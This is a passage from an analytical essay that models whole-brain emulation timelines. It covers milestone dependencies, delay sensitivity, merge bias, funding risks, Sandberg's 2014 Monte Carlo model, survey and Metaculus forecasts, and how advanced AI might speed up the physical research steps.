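| Structure-to-function inference | 2034 | Three years after either the fish or the fly emulation passes |
| Mouse map | 2033 | Separate from the small-brain work |
| Mouse emulation | 2038 | Four years after inference and the map are both ready |
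| Human brain preservation | 2032 | Separate from the animal work |
| Human scan | 2044 | Six years after the mouse emulation and preservation are both ready |
| Human emulation | 2048 | Four years after the scan |

The whole calendar fits into one formula, in which min picks the earlier of two dates and max the later:

human emulation = max( max( min(fish, fly) + 3, map ) + 4, preservation ) + 10

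The fish emulation passes before the fly emulation, so the min is 2031 and inference is ready in 2034. The map is already finished by then, so the mouse emulation passes in 2038. Preservation has been ready since 2032, so the human emulation follows ten years after the mouse, in 2048. Those ten years are six for the scan and four for building and testing.

### What a five-year delay does

Each row of the next table delays one milestone and leaves the other durations alone.

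| What is five years late | Slack | Human emulation | Change in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish dataset | None | 2050 | +2 |
| Fly emulation alone | Unlimited while the fish is on time | 2048 | 0 |
| Both small-brain emulations | None | 2053 | +5 |
| Structure-to-function inference | None | 2053 | +5 |
| Mouse map | 1 year | 2052 | +4 |
| Mouse emulation | None | 2053 | +5 |
| Preservation | 6 years | 2048 | 0 |
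| Preservation, if ten years late | 6 years | 2052 | +4 |
| Human scan | None | 2053 | +5 |
| Final building and testing | None | 2053 | +5 |

If the fish dataset arrives in 2032 instead of 2027, the fish emulation passes in 2036. The fly emulation passes in 2033, so the project moves on without waiting for the fish. Inference is ready in 2036, the mouse emulation in 2040 and the human scan in 2046, so the human emulation arrives in 2050. The five-year delay moves the final date by only two years because the project has a second animal to rely on.

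That result holds only if the fly is a full substitute. If researchers need recordings and wiring from the same animal to develop inference, they must wait for the fish dataset. Inference would then finish seven years after the dataset, as in the original calendar, and the human emulation would be the full five years late.

If the mouse map is finished in 2038, five years late, it arrives four years after inference is ready in 2034. The mouse emulation then passes in 2042, the human scan ends in 2048 and the human emulation arrives in 2052. Because the map had one year of slack, its five-year delay moves the final date by four years.

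The 2033 date for the map in this row is early. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, cites researchers who expect a mouse connectome to take another 10 to 15 years. Counting from 2026, the map would be finished between 2036 and 2041, which would move the human emulation to between 2050 and 2055.

The rows can't be added together to find the effect of two delays. A five-year delay to the fly doesn't move the final date, and the same delay to the fish pushes it back two years, but both together push it back five because each animal can substitute for the other. Delaying inference pushes the date back five years and delaying the mouse map pushes it back four, but delaying both pushes it back only five because the two delays overlap.

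Preservation looks unimportant in the table only because the table counts years, and late preservation costs people instead.

If the mouse emulation passed ten years late, in 2048, the human one would move to 2058. Schons's error bars allow the human emulation to be 20 to 50 years late, so another 10 to 40 years would have to come from delays after the mouse emulation, such as a failed scan, a long search for money or an emulation that repeatedly fails its learning tests.

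### Preparing the human scan before the mouse passes

Some of the six years for the human scan can come before the mouse emulation is finished. Suppose preparation takes four years and scanning takes two, with preparation including work such as choosing a microscope design, building the machines, training staff and practising on spare tissue. A funder who starts preparing in 2034 could be ready to scan when the mouse emulation passes in 2038. The scan would then end in 2040, and the human emulation would arrive in 2044 instead of 2048.

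A funder who doesn't wait for the mouse work risks buying the wrong microscopes. With the fast optics described earlier, which nobody has built yet, a human scan takes about 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in two years would take 8,000 microscopes, or about $2 billion at $250,000 each. If the mouse work then showed that a scan needs finer resolution or a different kind of label, the funder might have to replace them and repeat the four years of preparation. The human emulation would then arrive in 2048, no earlier than if the funder had waited.

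At even odds, starting early would on average save two years and lose $1 billion. That seems a fair price in a project costing tens of billions. The funder could improve the odds by doing the cheap work first and ordering the microscopes last, in about 2037, when the mouse emulation may already have passed its short tests.

Even with early preparation, a delay in the mouse emulation delays the human one. If the mouse emulation passes in 2043, the human one arrives in 2049, five years later than it would have without the delay, and 8,000 microscopes sit idle in the meantime.

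### Why parallel steps tend to finish late

So far, each date has been a single year. Real dates are uncertain, and that uncertainty makes the schedule later on average, even if no single step's estimate is too optimistic.

Suppose two steps are due in the same year, and each has a standard deviation of three years, meaning that it has about a two-thirds chance of finishing within three years of its due date. The next step has to wait for the later of the two. If A and B are the finishing dates, the later one is

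(A + B) / 2 + |A − B| / 2

that is, the midpoint plus half the gap between them. On average, the midpoint is the due date. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives the average gap for two bell-shaped distributions as 1.128 standard deviations, so the average delay is

½ × 1.128 × 3 ≈ 1.7 years

With three parallel steps, the average delay rises to 2.5 years.

A milestone that depends on several tasks is more likely to be late than any one of them, an effect project planners call merge bias. The US Government Accountability Office's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of a building that can open only after both its wiring and its plumbing pass their tests. If each test has a 60% chance of being on time, the chance that both are on time is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. A third test with the same odds lowers it to 22%.

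The mouse emulation needs both inference and the mouse map, which the calendar schedules for 2034 and 2033. The one-year gap slightly reduces the expected delay. If each date has a spread of three years, both are ready in early 2035 on average, about 1.2 years later than the calendar says. The map has a 41% chance of finishing after inference, so a manager who looked only at the critical path, which runs through inference, would miss a substantial risk of delay.

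GAO's *Path Convergence* recommends checking how much slack each step has before it joins the others. Preservation is expected to finish six years before the mouse emulation. With the same three-year spreads, it has only an 8% chance of finishing after the mouse emulation, and it pushes back the average date by which both are done by about two months.

Inference needs only the fish or the fly, so having both as candidates shortens the expected schedule. The earlier of two uncertain dates is, on average, earlier than either due date. With spreads of three years, the first small-brain emulation would pass about 11 months before 2031. This estimate assumes that the fish and the fly succeed or fail independently, and they may not.

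### When one cause delays several steps

Slack can absorb a delay to one milestone, but not a halt to all work at once. If a loss of funding froze all the work from 2028 to 2031, every unfinished milestone would move back three years, including the ones with slack, and the human emulation would arrive in 2051. A three-year delay to the fly alone would not change the final date, and a three-year delay to the mouse map alone would push it back two years.

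Shared causes also make the final date much less certain. Five steps follow in sequence after the fish dataset: the fish emulation, inference, the mouse emulation, the human scan and the final testing. If each has an independent spread of three years, early steps partly offset late ones, and the total spread is 3 × √5, or about 6.7 years. If a common cause makes them all early or late together, the spreads add up to 15 years.

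American public funding is the clearest example of a common cause. The BRAIN Initiative, which pays for much of the mouse mapping, grew to $680 million by 2023. Its budget for fiscal year 2025 was $321 million, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers dream big amid shifts in leadership, funding*. Part of the money came from the 21st Century Cures Act, which stops funding the programme after fiscal year 2026. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* attributes an effective 40% cut in 2024 to a fall in Cures Act money while the regular budget stayed flat.

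According to a letter to Congress published by Caregiver Action Network (2026), an American charity for people who care for sick relatives, flat funding in fiscal year 2027 would cut the initiative by another $195 million. The letter asked for $468 million. A cut of that size would directly slow the mouse map, and it would also slow development of the recording and labelling methods that inference depends on.

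An institution can also be a shared cause of delay. The cancelled Harvard grants supported mouse-mapping teams at several sites, according to The Transmitter. Harvard is also a partner in the fish project, so a dispute between the university and a government can threaten both the mouse and fish milestones. Google's researchers work on the fish, mouse and human maps, so all three could be delayed if Google closed that team.

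Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the field is also small enough for one person's arrival or departure to change its course. They recommend focused research organisations and specialised start-ups with reliable long-term funding, alongside university laboratories. Having several funders in different countries would also help, because the British mouse work, for instance, could continue through an American budget cut.

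More money would not solve every problem that the fish and fly modellers share. If they make the same wrong guesses about synapse strengths or chemical signals, both emulations fail, and the final date moves by the largest amount in the small-brain part of the table instead of the smallest.

### Sandberg's model of 2014

Anders Sandberg tried to put all this uncertainty into one calculation long before most of today's data existed. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, had a computer generate 100,000 possible futures with randomly chosen values. In each one, a human emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is met:

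T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

To calculate the hardware date, the program first chose how much biological detail an emulation needs, which determined the computing power required. It then chose a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and how the price of computing would change over time. The hardware date was when the budget could first buy the required computing power.

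For the other two dates, the program picked a year within the next 30 for serious work on human-scale scanning to begin. Scanning then took ten years on average, with a spread of ten years. Work on the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model began in the same year, but its duration had a spread of 30 years, because Sandberg saw no good way to estimate how long an open-ended scientific problem would take.

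Half of the futures that produced an emulation did so by 2064, and the middle half did so between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% had one before 2040. In a fifth of all futures, computing never became cheap enough, and Sandberg excluded these when calculating the dates. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

These percentages depended heavily on how Sandberg extended the trend in computing prices. With an older set of price data, the median date moved to 2059 and hardware came last in only 32% of cases. With a simple exponential curve fitted to the long-term trend, the median date was 2115 and hardware usually came last. Sandberg warned that the model mostly combined his own guesses and that readers should treat its predictions very skeptically.

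The hardware share is now out of date, because the largest AI clusters could probably already run a human emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names better experimental data, not hardware or algorithms, as the main need. Sandberg also counted only processing speed, because he expected storage to be sufficient many years earlier, but memory is now the tighter constraint.

Hardware could become the limit again if an emulation has to track individual proteins. In Sandberg's 2014 model, emulation was unlikely to be feasible at all if it needed more than about 10³³ operations a second, which is roughly what that level of detail requires. At the levels of detail most researchers expect, the date depends on progress in biology instead. Among the model's simulated futures in which hardware was not the last milestone reached, neuroscience was last about four times as often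 as scanning.

The last requirement to be met still sets the date, and Sandberg is right that it also affects how much warning people get. If hardware is last, everyone can see human emulation coming, because emulations of smaller animals already work and only the computer is too small. If neuroscience is last, the field might seem to make no progress for decades and then succeed suddenly. Computing could be so cheap by then that people could run many emulations almost immediately.

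Sandberg's 2014 model does not include a mouse emulation or a funder who waits for one. Scanning and neuroscience start together and run in parallel in that model, while the 2048 calendar puts them largely in sequence. If a funder were willing to pay for both from the start, the schedule would be closer to Sandberg's.

### What neuroscientists and forecasters expect

Neuroscientists give much later dates than Schons does. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. Thirty-three had published on the physical traces of memory, and the other 279 had presented work at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated a worm, and did the same for a mouse and a human.

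| | Small brain | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative calendar | 2031 (fish) | 2038 | 2048 |
| Neuroscientists, 10% confident | 2035 (worm) | 2045 | 2075 |
| Neuroscientists, 50% confident | 2045 (worm) | 2065 | 2125 |
| Neuroscientists, 90% confident | 2055 (worm) | 2095 | 2200 |

The neuroscientists' median dates in the survey are later than the calendar's by 14 years for the small brain, 27 for the mouse and 77 for the human. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the step from a mouse emulation to a human one, which takes ten years in the calendar and 60 by the survey medians.

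Part of the difference comes from the question. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked about an emulation that would behave indistinguishably from the particular brain it was based on, which is closer to a person-specific emulation than to Schons's generic one. Respondents also had to choose from a list of years that went from 2095 to 2125 to 2150, so someone who expected a human emulation in 2112 would have had to answer 2125.

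Only 12.1% of the memory researchers and 7.3% of the conference group responded. The invitation said only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation and its critics are unlikely to have been especially drawn to it. It is harder to know how much weight the dates deserve, because few of these scientists plan billion-dollar scanning projects, and expertise in memory doesn't make someone good at predicting microscope prices.

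Their views on memory are closer to their own field, and they matter for the schedule because how memories are stored affects what a scan has to record. Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular details. But most also thought that reading out a memory would, at least in some cases, require knowing the types and positions of individual molecules. If they are right, the human scan needs many labels and is the main concern among the milestones in the table.

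Of the survey respondents, 45.6% agreed that someone with a perfect static map of a brain, down to its molecules, could in principle read out at least one specific memory, and 32.1% disagreed. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that an ideally preserved brain would keep enough information to decode some memories, but answers clustered around 75% and 10%. Memory researchers were less optimistic than the conference group (30% against 50%), but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance.

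The median estimate was a 40% chance of emulating an animal, including its long-term memories, from its preserved brain if researchers had recordings only from other members of its species. With recordings of the animal's own brain cells, it was 62%. This supports recording the mouse before slicing its brain, but nobody can record a human brain cell by cell.

Hobbyist and professional forecasters fall in between. In 2025, the combined estimate of 173 forecasters on the site Metaculus was November 2073, according to its still-open question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital* (2016) gives the range for the same question as January 2042 to 2207. The calendar's 2048 is near the early end of that range, as one would expect of a schedule with no failures in it.

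### How much could AI shorten the schedule?

The calendar supports part of Schons's doubt that AI's gains will multiply across dozens of dependent steps. When steps run in sequence, the years saved at each one add up, but the speed-ups don't multiply. Steps that run in parallel limit the gain further. If AI made inference ten times faster, three years of work would take about four months, but the human emulation would arrive only one year earlier because the mouse map still wouldn't be finished until 2033.

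The next table shows what happens if AI halves the time that different steps take from 2027 onwards.

| Steps that take half as long | Human emulation |
|---|---|
| None | 2048 |
| Small-brain emulations, inference, mouse emulation and final testing | 2043 |
| The same steps and the mouse map | Mid-2040 |
| The same steps, the mouse map and the human scan | Mid-2037 |

In the last two rows, the mouse emulation passes in the middle of 2032. Preservation, due in 2032, would have about six months of slack instead of six years. Good AI could therefore make the milestone with the most slack urgent, and preservation is among the hardest milestones for AI to speed up. Software can suggest better chemicals, but teams still have to test them on animals, and legislators have to decide when a procedure may begin.

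Proofreading and model fitting are the easiest steps for AI to take over. For inference, AI can choose which measurements to make, but they still have to be made in living tissue. The mouse learning tests take up to two months, and staining a block of human brain takes days, even with better planning.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay on an online forum, asks how long a human emulation would take if superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work, already existed. It treats proofreading and data analysis as almost free. Three physical stages remain, and they largely have to happen in order:

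1. *Learn the rules by which neurons change.* Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. A million measurements might cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements $5–10 billion.
2. *Test the whole process on a mouse.* Even if each round of building and testing took only two months, this would add several months.
3. *Scan a human brain.* The chemistry takes at least several weeks. Beyond that, more machines mean a faster scan, so finishing in three months would take about four times as many microscopes as finishing in a year.

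The essay estimates a total of about six months if nearly everything works the first time and about $10 billion is available for equipment. It says more than 12 months is more realistic and suggests that a cautious team might add tests on other species, such as monkeys.

This number is very different from the 21 years between 2027 and 2048 because the two estimates rest on different assumptions. Schons assumes that people run the laboratories, with AI as a tool, and that funders want proof before they pay. The essay's estimate depends on an AI that can plan every experiment and a budget that lets thousands of machines work in parallel. Most of the calendar's 21 years goes on raising money, building machines, training people and recovering from mistakes, and very little is time that chemistry or biology strictly requires.

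Schons's strongest doubts are about recovering from mistakes. A superintelligent AI would presumably make fewer, but it couldn't avoid them all by reasoning alone, because nobody yet has the measurements that would show which details of a neuron matter. Some mistakes also take a long time to show up. If an antifreeze recipe that needs nine months to soak through a human brain turned out to be wrong, testing another the same way could take nine more.

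Testing is the other weak point in the six-month figure. Ten rounds of a 28-day learning test take 280 days in real time. The essay estimates that a human emulation could run at up to about five times real speed, which would cut this to 56 days. That fits within six months but leaves little room for other problems. A year or two seems a more believable minimum, even with AI of this kind.

Forecasters are more doubtful still. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* shows a combined estimate of 1.5% that human mind uploading will happen within five years of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Only 49 people had answered, uploading a particular person is harder than building a generic emulation, and general intelligence is less capable than superintelligence. Still, such a low estimate suggests that most of the forecasters expected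 physical work or a lack of interest to delay uploading by far more than a year.

If the essay is even roughly right, a sufficiently capable AI would change how delays work. The human emulation would arrive on whichever of these dates came first:

min(2048 + delays, year of superintelligent AI + years of physical work)

Suppose such an AI arrives in 2040, someone decides to use it for whole-brain emulation, and the physical work takes two years. The human emulation then arrives in 2042, whether the fly emulation passed its tests in 2033 or 2038. The essay estimates that everything the field does before general AI arrives would shorten the remaining work by only half a month to three months, because the AI could redo most of it quickly. If that is right, most of the delays in the table, except late preservation, would no longer matter.
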